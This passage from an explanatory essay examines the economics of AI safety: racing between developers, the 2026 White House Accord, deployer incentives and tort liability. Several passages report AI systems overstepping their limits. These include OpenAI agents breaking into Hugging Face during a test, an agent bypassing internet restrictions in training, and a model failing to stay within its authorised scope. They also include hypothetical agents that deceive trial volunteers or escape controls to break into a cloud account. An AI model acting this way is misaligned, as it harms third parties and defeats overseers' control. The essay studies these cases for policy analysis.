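The contest accounts for 65% of the gap, averaged over both orders. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed from 75% to 25%, the contest's average share falls to 44%, and the uncounted harm becomes the larger cause.

One developer acting alone achieves little. If it cuts its research share to 0.06%, its rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as the common rule achieves. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about unilateral commitments. In Gan's model, the rivals' response depends on how large the prize is compared with what every developer keeps anyway. With a smaller prize, a little restraint by one company makes the others speed up.

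Requiring more safety work from every developer reduces the risk of catastrophe, but racing developers offset part of the gain by doing more capability research. If every developer had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, five times the original share, racing developers would take computing power away from customers and raise capability research from 50% to 75%, the entire remainder. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75.0% to 53.6%. It would be 4.1% if developers also followed a common rule on research.

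### How far to trust the numbers

Gan's figures describe a scenario, and he says they are not estimates of any company's abilities or of the real risk. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of developers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are that group's judgements.

Gan also assumes that racing developers put 50% of their computing power into research, then works out how strongly the prize must reward speed to make them do so. The model therefore can't show that companies race this fast, and the large role of the contest at that speed follows partly from assuming the speed. The model does show that, on these assumptions, impatience and uncounted harm alone would not be enough to make developers race this fast.

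Even this holds only if the risk is high. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, impatience and uncounted harm alone push developers past the 50% share. In surveys, AI researchers have given median estimates of 5–10%, but they were answering a broader question. An estimate that assumes a full-speed takeoff should be higher.

A research share of 0.06% is close to a complete stop, and no government has proposed enforcing one for 69 months. If the common rule is allowed to delay the end of the period by at most 12 months, the best research share is 7.7%, and the chance of catastrophe is still 47%.

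The common rule in the model also maximises the developers' joint profits. It leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, which favours going even slower, and the benefit to customers of getting better models sooner, which favours going faster. It treats the danger as over once the takeoff period ends, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that even if developers at first prevent people from misusing a perfectly obedient AI system for catastrophic ends, such misuse might still happen long afterwards.

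The models give more consistent results on the number of companies. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting the same resources among more companies shifts them from safety to speed. In Gan's model, where each new developer brings its own computing power, the research share is 11% with two developers, 50% with three and 95% with four. When he fixes the hazard for each developer instead of for the whole industry, adding developers does not necessarily make each one race harder, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculated.

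The two models differ on the effects of better safety research. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because a company that stays at the threshold can advance faster and gives up less by not racing. In Gan's, developers use some of the extra safety to speed up. When safety research becomes 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged pace, but developers raise their research share to 61% and the risk falls only to 66%. Safety research helps in both models, but whether it also discourages racing seems to depend on whether companies can avoid the risk by staying within a safety threshold or some risk always remains.

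### The White House Accord

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing the growth of AI abilities so that safety research can catch up. He also committed Anthropic to admitting embedded outside evaluators. Fudenberg and Koh recount that the heads of several rival developers soon voiced support. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

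The text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, commits each company to four layers of controls:

- monitoring of its models' abilities and alignment, and controls to ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways"
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
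- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also promise to meet to set standards, and the text says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. The text sets no penalties, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or single testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

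Gan predicts that the accord will not slow the race, because its terms don't cover speed. Each developer can still choose its own research share and gains as much as before from finishing early. The accord can reduce risk by making developers do more or better safety work, but the 25% example suggests that this reduction is limited. In that example, the chance of catastrophe stayed above one half even with five times the safety effort, when speed was not limited.

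The prediction follows almost directly from the assumption that audits don't affect speed, and that assumption could be wrong. If a board committee refused to release a model until engineers had fixed a fault, the audit would cause a delay. Gan's model doesn't cover how well audits work. Still, a committee that delayed a release for six months would face the same pressure from competitors as a chief executive who did so, and the accord gives it no assurance that rival boards would delay theirs too. The accord also doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, so it does little to help them see each other's progress, which pacing depends on in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

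### What developers have done

Two changes in developers' own rules fit the racing argument well. Anthropic used to pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge in version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI's equivalent policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

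In the middle row of the earlier table, a sensible company would pledge to wait if its rival waits. Such a pledge holds back the rival only if the rival expects to lose something by rushing and believes that the company will otherwise keep its promise to wait. A clause that only permits a company to relax its safeguards leaves it free to decide, under commercial pressure, whether the condition for relaxing them has been met.

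Later in 2026, the same two companies paused some of their training, which one might not expect from the argument. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's own *Path to Astra* (2026) says that it kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks.

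In September, after an agent got around internet restrictions during training, OpenAI announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

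These decisions show that companies can exercise restraint despite competition. They are also consistent with the argument above that companies will hold back less than they would jointly choose. A two-week pause is compatible with that argument, and a two-month pause would be too. This makes the argument hard to test, since nobody knows what pace the companies would choose together.

The reasons for the pauses matter more than their length. One possible reason is self-interest. An agent that breaks into other companies' computers is a bad product, and its maker can expect angry customers and lawsuits whether or not it has rivals. In the inequality, *B* and *R* are both large. OpenAI's pauses followed failures of its own systems, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor test results, as one would expect if self-interest were the main reason.

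The companies may also have wanted to act before the government did. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 the US government effectively took two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by subjecting them to export controls, then worked with the company to strengthen security before making them available. Any developer with a recent security failure would have had this in mind. Pausing is also easier for a developer that already has a leading product on sale, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra.

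Concern about a shared catastrophe could have played a part too, and people inside the companies may sincerely feel it. But the timing is weak evidence for it, because that concern would have applied just as much before the failures. Better evidence would be a company that paused without first having an embarrassing incident and stayed paused even as it lost customers to a rival that carried on.

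### Whether companies may agree to slow down

If the obstacle is that developers can't be sure what their rivals will do, the obvious remedy is an agreement between them. Competition law complicates this, because it exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less. An agreement to develop more slowly resembles an agreement to limit output, because it would delay better products for every customer.

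US law does leave some room for cooperation. Gan explains that under Justice Department guidance on the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, officials judge qualifying joint ventures and work on common standards by a "rule of reason". They weigh the benefits of the cooperation against its harm to competition, instead of treating it as illegal in itself. A shared test for whether a model helps people make weapons would probably qualify. A shared cap on research would be harder to defend, although Gan argues for treating standards on safety and research pace differently from agreements on prices or output. Even the accord's promise that signatories will meet to set standards may raise antitrust concerns, according to a law firm's notice that he cites.

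So competition law hinders agreements on pace more than agreements on safety tests, and agreements on pace are the ones that would slow the race in his model. If a law set the pace, the companies would not need to agree on one themselves. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that companies may support such rules because common constraints relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. Critics whom Fudenberg and Koh cite suspect that the rules would mainly protect the profits of the leading companies. The same rule could do both, so a chief executive's enthusiasm for regulation is weak evidence of whether it would make anyone safer.

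A US law would also leave foreign developers free to continue. In May 2026, Trump cancelled the signing of an order on reviewing advanced models because he disliked the text. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to do anything that would get in the way of that lead (Fortune, 2026).

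## Developers and the businesses that use their models

Developers and deployers can sometimes do the same safety work, but they have different advantages. A developer can improve a model once for everyone who uses it. A deployer knows what its own product is for, and it often hears about failures first because customers complain to the company whose product they are using.

In Tsoy's example, travel agencies use chatbots built on a developer's model. If a chatbot wrongly tells a customer that the law entitles her to a full refund, she will phone the agency and may never learn which company trained the model. The agency can train the chatbot further on its own records of conversations about cancellations, or it can pay the developer to do more safety training on public or computer-generated text. That text fits the agency's bookings less well, but the training also improves every other agency's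 chatbot.

Suppose that 200 agencies use the model and that fixing the problem costs each of them $20,000, or $4 million in total. If the developer could get the same result for $1 million, the agencies would save $3 million by paying it to do so. But each agency would rather let the other 199 pay.

### How Tsoy's model works

Tsoy studies one developer that sells access to a model to several competing deployers. The model lowers the deployers' costs, but its mistakes also cost them money, through fines or a damaged reputation. Safety training makes mistakes rarer. The companies act in this order:

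1. The developer decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each deployer negotiates an access fee with the developer.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety training to add.
4. The deployers compete for customers by choosing how much to sell.

In the basic version, the developer pays nothing when an accident happens, so it cares about safety only because of the fee. The fee covers the cost of running the model plus a share of what the deployer gains by using it. If extra safety training makes the chatbot worth $10,000 more to an agency, and the developer's bargaining power gets it 40% of such gains, it collects another $4,000 from that agency. (If a court made the developer pay part of the same damages, it would recover the money through a higher fee.)

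A deployer chooses its own training by this rule:

*k*∗ = max(0, *k*ₘ − *n*^ρ), where *k*ₘ = (β × *b* × *A* / λ)^(1/(1 + β))

- *k*∗ is the training the deployer adds, counted in data points, which are examples for the model to learn from.
- *n* is the developer's training, also in data points. It starts at 1 instead of 0 to allow for the model's basic safety before any extra training.
- ρ (rho), between 0 and 1, measures how well the developer's data carries over to the deployer's task. *n*^ρ is the developer's effective contribution. If ρ is ½, 3,600 of the developer's data points do as much good as 60 of the agency's own.
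- *k*ₘ is the total effective training at which more is no longer worth its cost to the deployer.
- *b* is the accident penalty, or how much a lack of safety training adds to the cost of each sale.
- β (beta) measures how quickly training reduces accidents. If β is 1, twice the training means half the accidents.
- *A* is how strongly the deployer's profit reacts to a change in its cost per sale.
- λ (lambda) is what one data point costs the deployer.

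An extra data point is worth buying if it reduces accident losses by more than it costs, λ. The reduction shrinks as training data accumulates, and at *k*ₘ it equals λ. The deployer sees how much data the developer has contributed and adds whatever is needed to reach *k*ₘ.

If β is 1, the exponent in the formula is ½, so quadrupling the accident penalty *b* doubles *k*ₘ, say from 100 to 200. The chatbot then makes half as many mistakes, but each costs four times as much, so the agency pays twice as much for accidents. Its target for training also doubles.

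If *k*ₘ stays at 100 and the developer's effective contribution rises from 60 to 80, the agency cuts its own training from 40 to 20 and the total stays at 100. A law that required the developer to make this increase would therefore prevent no accidents. If the law required the developer to contribute 120, the agency would add nothing and the total would rise to 120.

### Too much training in one place, too little in another

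Tsoy compares what the companies do with what would maximise the whole industry's profits. Competition generally pushes the deployers above that level. An agency with a better chatbot gains customers from other agencies, but the industry as a whole gains nothing when customers switch.

According to the formulas, if ten agencies offer services halfway between unrelated and identical, each agency's profit is four times as sensitive to its own costs as the industry's profit is. With β at 1, each agency then aims for twice as much training as the industry would choose. But more competitors don't necessarily make chatbots safer. With ten agencies instead of two, each sells less and has less to gain from improving its chatbot, so its training target is about a third lower.

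The developer, by contrast, may do too little, because it doesn't receive the full benefit of its work. Suppose that 160 agencies each want a total of 100 and that ρ is ½. Suppose also that a data point costs every company $100, and that the developer gets half of any gain through a flat subscription fee. The developer stops at 1,600 data points, an effective contribution of 40. One more would save the agencies two data points between them, worth $200, but the developer would collect only $100, just enough to cover its cost.

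| | Developer's data points | Effective contribution | Added by each agency | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the companies do | 1,600 | 40 | 60 | $1.12 million |
| Cheapest way to reach 100 | 6,400 | 80 | 20 | $0.96 million |

The chatbots are equally safe in both rows. As long as deployers make up the difference, a developer that does too little wastes money but doesn't cause accidents. If the developer's contribution is above *k*ₘ, deployers add nothing, so any shortfall in the developer's work makes the product less safe.

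The agencies would be willing to pay for the cheaper arrangement if they acted together, but they negotiate separately, and only after the developer has done its training. Tsoy suggests that a government could subsidise the developer's safety work and recover part of the money by taxing the companies that benefit. The developer also does more safety training when it charges a flat subscription than when it charges by the token, because per-token charges discourage deployers from using the model and leave the developer with a smaller share of the gain.

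Tsoy expects these results to change little if several developers compete, because a deployer with an alternative would mainly pay a lower fee. In the racing models, more developers mean less safety, but those models are about how fast companies build more capable systems, whereas Tsoy's deployers buy an AI model that already exists.

The model is also limited to everyday errors, such as bad advice, and leaves out catastrophic risks. It assumes that deployers are similar, that none of them can use AI to drive the others out of business, and that regulators enforce every rule perfectly. It counts an accident only if a deployer loses money. The loss to the charity whose website an AI agent overwhelmed would not appear in *b* unless a court or someone else made the deployer pay. Training that is excessive for the industry could therefore still be too little for the public.

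### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard never lowers the total amount of training, although a very strict one could make companies abandon the product. However, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) find in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a weak standard for deployers can leave the final product less safe than no standard at all.

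In their model too, a developer works on safety first and a deployer then adds to it. The two companies share the revenue in fixed proportions. In the simplest version, customers pay only for safety. In an example rescaled into dollars, each point of safety brings in $1 million, which the companies split equally. Each point a company adds costs more than the one before. Adding 10 points costs $1 million, 25 points cost $6.25 million and 50 points cost $25 million.

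Without a rule, the developer and the deployer each add 25 points of safety, and the product reaches 50. If the government requires the finished product to reach at least 40, which is below its current level, the developer can add nothing and rely on the deployer to reach 40 alone. Safety falls by 10 points, so the developer loses $5 million in revenue but saves $6.25 million in costs.

The table applies Laufer and colleagues' formulas to several rules.

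| Rule | Points from the developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 50 | $18.75 million | $18.75 million |
| Product must reach 40 | 0 | 40 | $20 million | $4 million |
| Product must reach 60 | 5 | 60 | $29.7 million | $0 |
| Developer must reach 50 | 50 | 75 | $12.5 million | $31.25 million |
| Developer must reach 50, product 100 | 50 | 100 | $25 million | $25 million |

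In this example, any standard for the product between 37.5 and 50 reduces safety. A cautious regulator could easily choose one in this range by setting it slightly below current practice to avoid burdening anyone. A standard of 60 raises safety, but the developer leaves the deployer so much of the work that the deployer earns nothing.

Both companies earn more under the rules in the bottom row than with no rule. Without a rule, they could promise each other to do as much as these rules require, but the deployer would profit by breaking its promise once the developer had done its part. The developer would expect this and do less from the start. A law that binds both companies can therefore benefit them, which may be one reason some companies ask for regulation.

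The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Laufer and colleagues also study products for which customers pay for both performance and safety. They prove that, with costs that rise in the same way, some weak standard for deployers backfires whenever both companies would invest in both qualities without a rule. In their simulations, the effect remained when the companies could negotiate how to split the revenue. They left competition between deployers to later research.

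### Why the two models disagree

The models differ in how the deployer responds when the developer does less. In Tsoy's model, the deployer always makes up the difference because it wants a particular total. A standard below that total has no effect, since the deployer would exceed it anyway. In the dollar example, however, the deployer adds 25 points whatever the developer has done, because the 26th would cost it more than it earned. It makes up for a shortfall only when a legal standard requires it to, which gives the developer a new opportunity to do less.

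Tsoy attributes the disagreement to Laufer and colleagues' cost formula and to their omission of competition and a detailed process for negotiating fees. The cost assumption alone seems enough to explain the disagreement. If deployers want the same total safety with or without a standard, a weak standard can't lower it, however the companies set their fees. The timing of the negotiations also affects the developer's incentives. Laufer and colleagues assume the companies agree on their shares before either does any work, so the developer keeps its percentage even if it does nothing. Tsoy assumes the developer negotiates after the work is done and gets a lower fee for a less safe model.

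The more realistic assumption probably depends on the safety measure. If a chatbot has seen too few examples of cancelled bookings, an agency can collect more at a fairly steady cost, as in Tsoy's model. If the fault lies deep in the model, each improvement may be harder than the last, and the warning about weak standards becomes more relevant.

Both models put the two companies' work on a single scale, so enough work by one can replace work by the other. This doesn't fit measures that only one of them can take, such as filtering the training data. A deployer can also make an AI model less safe. Laufer and colleagues note that other researchers have seen safety deteriorate when a company trained an AI model further to improve its performance. They also note that neither company's work can reduce safety in their own model.

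### What deployers say they do

Surveys can show which measures deployers use, but not whether either model explains their choices. One of the more detailed is Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), which the Australian government's National AI Centre sponsored. In April and May 2025, the research company surveyed 418 people with significant influence over AI strategy in organisations that had at least 20 employees and were using or introducing AI. It gave them a list of 45 practices and asked, "Has your organisation done any of the following?"

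The most common practice, at 49%, was thoroughly documenting how the AI system was developed. Fewer had a formal process for challenging a decision made by AI (36%) or had carried out safety risk assessments (33%). Only 23% had specific controls for systems that learn or act on their own. Such controls matter more as businesses move from chatbots to agents.

The survey also asked respondents to rate their organisation's performance out of 10. Many gave high marks in areas where far fewer organisations had adopted the corresponding practice.

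| Area | Had adopted the practice | Rated performance 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Regular, rigorous testing | 34% | 54% |
| Continuing monitoring | 33% | 56% |
| Human intervention in AI decisions | 37% | 58% |

The two questions used slightly different descriptions, and an organisation could do well in an area without using the exact practice listed. Still, the gap is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask only how well a company manages AI risk. The adoption figures may also be too high, because respondents described their own organisations and nobody checked their answers.

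Having a policy was much more common than testing a system. In the same survey, 94% of respondents said their organisation had some AI standard or guideline, which could be one it had written itself. Organisations with at least 1,000 employees had adopted 16 of the 45 practices on average, compared with 13 for those with fewer than 100.

Fifth Quadrant also asked organisations with standards or guidelines what value they had gained from them. The most common answer was greater efficiency and reduced risk, at 52%, and 46% reported savings from better risk management. These answers suggest that some measures pay for themselves, but the question presupposed a gain, and people who had introduced a policy might not want to call it useless.

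The company later put a version of the index online so that any organisation could assess itself, and nearly 250 did. It published the results as *Most Australian AI has no safety net*. Organisations that volunteer may well take AI safety more seriously than average, so their results are a poor guide to what deployers in general do.

### Obstacles to using AI, and to using it safely

There is much less evidence on why deployers leave out safety measures. Official research in the UK has concentrated on what stops businesses from using AI at all. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned *AI Adoption Research* to explore those barriers. According to Technopolis, one of the two companies that did the research, it covered 3,500 businesses and included 100 in-depth interviews between February and May 2025. Only 16% of the businesses used any AI technology.

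AI use has since spread, at least among larger businesses. Among UK businesses with ten or more employees, the share using AI rose from 12% in late 2023 to 35% in mid-2026, according to Office for National Statistics (ONS) figures cited in the law firm CMS's *Rising AI Optimism, Untapped Potential* (2026). The Next Web reports that 41% of businesses in the ONS data saw no barriers to adopting AI.

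A business that sees no barrier to buying a chatbot may still lack the staff to test it, so the 41% figure is weak evidence about safety measures. Of the seven areas in the Australian survey that covered governance, risk, data, testing and human control, respondents were least likely to rate themselves highly on providing enough resources, skills and training. Together with the lower adoption among small organisations, this is limited evidence that a shortage of people and money is one obstacle. It doesn't show how much that obstacle matters compared with others, such as managers thinking the risk is too small to address.

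### Asking for safety in the contract

A deployer that can't test a model thoroughly could use its contract to require evidence from the developer. A travel agency, for example, might ask for the results of tests on legal advice, prompt notice of serious faults, and a warning before the developer changes the model. If the developer had to pay compensation for breaking these terms, it would have a financial reason to keep them.

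Laufer and colleagues point out that their legal minimums can also be read as contract terms. In the dollar example, a contract requiring the developer to reach 50 and the finished product to reach 100 would raise each company's profit from $18.75 million to $25 million. The companies could agree to this without a new law if each could check the other's work and enforce the terms. A contract might also solve the 160 agencies' problem if they bought access as a group and paid the developer in advance for more training.

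It is hard to know how often businesses ask for such terms, because private contracts are usually confidential. The closest evidence in the Australian survey is that only 21% of organisations had "assessed the vendor's claims on performance" when planning to use an outside model whose workings they couldn't fully see. This was the least common of the 45 practices, and even among the 50 organisations with the highest overall scores, only half had done it.

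The figure probably understates how many buyers check, since an organisation that builds its own models would have no vendor to assess. But the question was about performance, and a buyer can test whether a chatbot answers quickly and accurately without checking whether it gives dangerous advice. Checking a claim is also easier than getting a large developer to accept a penalty if the claim is false. A travel agency with 20 employees would probably have to accept the developer's standard terms or find another supplier, while a large bank might be able to negotiate.

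## Liability for harm

A contract helps only the companies that sign it. The charity whose website an AI agent overwhelmed has no contract with anyone involved, so it has to rely on tort law, which lets people sue over wrongs other than broken contracts. If the charity wins, the court orders the responsible company to pay damages to make up for the loss. AI developers already face tort suits. US law requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*).

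Expecting to pay damages can change a company's behaviour before any accident happens. In the first worked example, a company turned down a $30 million measure because most of the harm it would prevent was external. The company would have adopted the measure if it had expected to pay for a quarter of that external harm on top of its own losses, but not for a fifth.

### Negligence and strict liability

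Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it caused even if it took reasonable care.

Van der Merwe and colleagues describe an accident in which a user tells an AI model to make money and the model hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. Suppose the account holders lose $50 million, and the developer had run every safety test its competitors run. Under negligence, the account holders would probably lose, because they must identify a reasonable precaution that the developer left out and show that it would have prevented the theft. Under strict liability, they need to prove only that the developer's model caused the loss, and the developer cannot use its tests as a defence.

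Now suppose that the yearly chance of such a theft is 20% with no precautions and 10% with the standard tests. Adding a new monitoring program, which no other developer uses, would cut it to 4%. (All the numbers are invented, and victims can always prove it when the tests would have stopped a theft.)

| Measure | Yearly cost | Average harm prevented per year | Damages saved under negligence | Damages saved under strict liability |
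|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tests | $2 million | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| New monitor, added to the tests | $1 million | $3 million | $0 | $3 million |

Both rules make the tests worth their cost, but only strict liability makes the monitor worth its cost too. The zero is a simplification, because a jury could decide that such a cheap monitor was a reasonable precaution even though nobody used it. The victims would first have to learn that the monitor existed and find an expert to say so in court, and Van der Merwe and colleagues note that many leading researchers have close professional and social ties to the developers.

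Courts generally treat a company's failure to follow industry custom as strong evidence of negligence. This helps a safety measure spread further once it is common. If most developers used a filter like Anthropic's against weapons misuse, a developer without one would have trouble defending that decision. The first developer to use such a filter gets much less legal benefit.

Negligence also gives developers little reason to delay a release. Even with the tests and the monitor, the model in the example causes $2 million of harm in an average year. Under negligence the developer expects to pay none of that, but under strict liability it expects to pay all of it, so it has some reason to wait if six more months of research would make the model safer. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares this to a road accident, where a court asks whether the driver was speeding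 or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk.

Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that a negligence rule may discourage companies from investigating or recording dangers, because victims could later use the records against them. They suggest that legislators could require such investigations or count them as evidence of care.

### The case for strict liability

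Courts already apply strict liability to activities they consider abnormally dangerous, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Gabriel Weil wants them to do the same for the creation of powerful AI systems that nobody fully understands. His main reason is that AI safety is an unsolved technical problem, so a developer can follow the best current practice and still release something dangerous. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), he adds that liability works even if the government doesn't know which precautions are needed, because the developer pays for the harm and has to work out how to prevent it.

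US courts may not agree. In deciding whether an activity warrants strict liability, they consider how large the risk is, whether care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is to society and how unusual it is. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that courts are reluctant to add new activities to those subject to strict liability, and that they usually don't hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a dangerous object it has already sold. The second point would be a stronger defence for a developer whose model anyone can download than for one that runs the model on its own servers. A state legislature could settle the matter by writing strict liability into law.

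Critics of strict liability worry that it would delay useful AI systems. Weil replies that if a system's benefits exceed its risks, the developer and its customers will be willing to pay for the harm and release it anyway. This holds as long as the benefits go to people who pay for the system. Suppose a system for detecting disease outbreaks is worth $100 million to the developer and its customers and prevents $300 million of illness among everyone else, with an expected harm of $150 million. Releasing it would leave society $250 million better off, but a strictly liable developer and its customers would be $50 million worse off. A subsidy could fix this. A strict rule in one country could also drive developers abroad, as Weil acknowledges.

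Even under strict liability, victims must prove what caused the harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses AI to steal someone's bank password. The victim may never learn that AI was involved. If she does, she may find that one company trained the model, another adapted it and another sold it. According to Weil, most US states let a victim collect the whole sum from any of the companies responsible, which can then claim shares from the others. In other states, each company pays only its own share. If a bankrupt deployer was 80% responsible for a $10 million loss and the developer 20%, the developer would owe the victim $10 million under the first rule and $2 million under the second.

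Liability is even harder to predict when someone deliberately misuses a model. A court may decide that a developer isn't responsible for a criminal act it couldn't have foreseen. Developers have publicly warned that people might misuse their models, which weakens that defence. But van der Merwe and colleagues point out that some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from suits over foreseeable misuse, and states could differ over AI too. The legal incentive to install misuse filters is therefore weaker and less certain than the number of potential victims would suggest.

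### When the harm is larger than the company

Whichever liability rule applies, a company can't pay more than it has. Steven Shavell analysed this problem in a 1986 paper, *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay for all the harm it causes, and the part it can't pay for doesn't deter it.

*AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes an example from Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, in which somebody uses a model released by Anthropic for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Ball values Anthropic at $800 billion, so even if the victims took the entire company, it would bear at most 16% of the harm. He concludes that companies have little incentive to avoid catastrophes if doing so is costly now.

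Baker thinks "little incentive" is too imprecise and tries to calculate how much incentive is missing. He assumes that victims could collect only $400 billion from the company, because much of its value is goodwill that would vanish before they were paid. If the chance of the attack is 1 in 10,000, preventing it is worth $500 million to society but only $40 million to the company. He also assumes that each extra dollar spent on safety does less good than the one before, and calculates that the company would spend $13.3 million, while $35.2 million would be best for society. On his assumptions, spending the additional $21.9 million would prevent about $100 million of expected harm.

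The limit also affects which safety measures a company prefers. It would gain from halving the chance of the attack, but not from an emergency shutdown system that halved the damage to $2.5 trillion, because it would still go bankrupt.

One proposed remedy, published by Oxford Law Blogs (2025), would require other AI companies to cover the damages that one of them can't pay. Riskier companies would pay more, according to a formula that might include their computing power and AI revenue. This would give developers a financial reason to object to a reckless competitor. But damages could still exceed what the companies can pay together. The attack Ball describes would bankrupt five companies worth $800 billion each, or $4 trillion in total.

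### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes making companies pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. They would pay through punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation for the harm itself.

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer severe side effects and sue. Compensation would cover their injuries. But a system that deceives people to reach its goals might have done far more damage in another setting, and Weil wants the drug company or developer to pay for that risk as well.

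The size of the award depends on how many near misses there are for each catastrophe. If there were 1,000 near misses for a $5 trillion catastrophe, courts would have to award $5 billion in punitive damages for each one. Weil told AXRP that insurance policies currently go up to about $10 billion, so a developer with enough insurance could pay. If there were only ten near misses, courts would have to award $500 billion for each, which few companies could pay. As Weil acknowledges, the proposal is therefore weakest against an AI system that behaves well until it can do enormous harm.

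A company might also learn to prevent near misses without making a catastrophe any less likely. Weil would therefore award punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest way to prevent the small harm would also have reduced the larger risk.

A near miss can do very little damage. For example, an AI agent might escape its developer's controls during a test, break into a stranger's cloud account and run up a $2,000 bill. If a jury decided that the same fault had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $5 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm would be $500 million, or 250,000 times the stranger's loss.

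Current US law would almost certainly not allow that award. Weil explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his longer legal article, that punitive damages require malicious or reckless conduct and that there is no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. The US Constitution also limits how far they can exceed compensation. If a court allowed ten times his loss, the stranger would get $20,000. Weil thinks legislators are more likely than judges to make the changes he wants.

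Weil's rule would still require someone to sue. The $2,000 loss would be enough for a suit, because the award depends on the risk, but the developer could avoid one by refunding the stranger the next day and settling quietly. If the agent had damaged only the developer's own computers, nobody would have a claim. The proposal would therefore have no effect on near misses in a developer's own tests, which include some of the most revealing ones.

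Weil's rule could plausibly apply to the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. The law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the attack involved "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks." Under the rule, a jury would have to put a dollar value on the harm such models might have caused elsewhere, and the opposing experts' estimates could easily differ by a factor of ten or more.

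Weil told AXRP that juries can be inaccurate as long as they aren't biased, since companies respond to what they expect to pay on average. That is true only if companies can afford the highest awards. In his reply to van der Merwe and colleagues, published by LawAI, he calls estimating the unrealised risk a "formidable epistemic challenge" but argues that every policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate. He is right, but some policies need a much less precise one. A jury has to name a sum, while a regulator can require a $1 million filter after deciding only that preventing the danger is worth more than that.

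### Chatbot lawsuits and what followed

Character.AI runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play fictional or famous characters. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026), the suit alleged that Character.AI neither alerted his parent nor offered help when he expressed suicidal thoughts.

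The defendants argued that the law on defective products didn't apply because a chatbot is a service. The court disagreed and let the case continue, according to Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*. The court pointed to alleged design defects, such as the lack of age confirmation and of ways to report problems. It didn't decide whether the chatbot had caused the boy's death.

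Both Character.AI and OpenAI later added protections for young users, but much else happened in the same period.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI and Google |
| May 2025 | The court lets her case continue |
| August 2025 | The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sue OpenAI |
| September 2025 | The US Federal Trade Commission questions both companies, and others, about children's use of chatbots; OpenAI introduces parental controls |
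| October 2025 | California passes a law on companion chatbots; Character.AI announces that it will bar under-18s from open-ended chats |
| Early 2026 | Character.AI and Google agree to settle several families' suits |
| January and May 2026 | Kentucky, then Pennsylvania, sues Character.AI |
| October 2026 | Character.AI files for bankruptcy |

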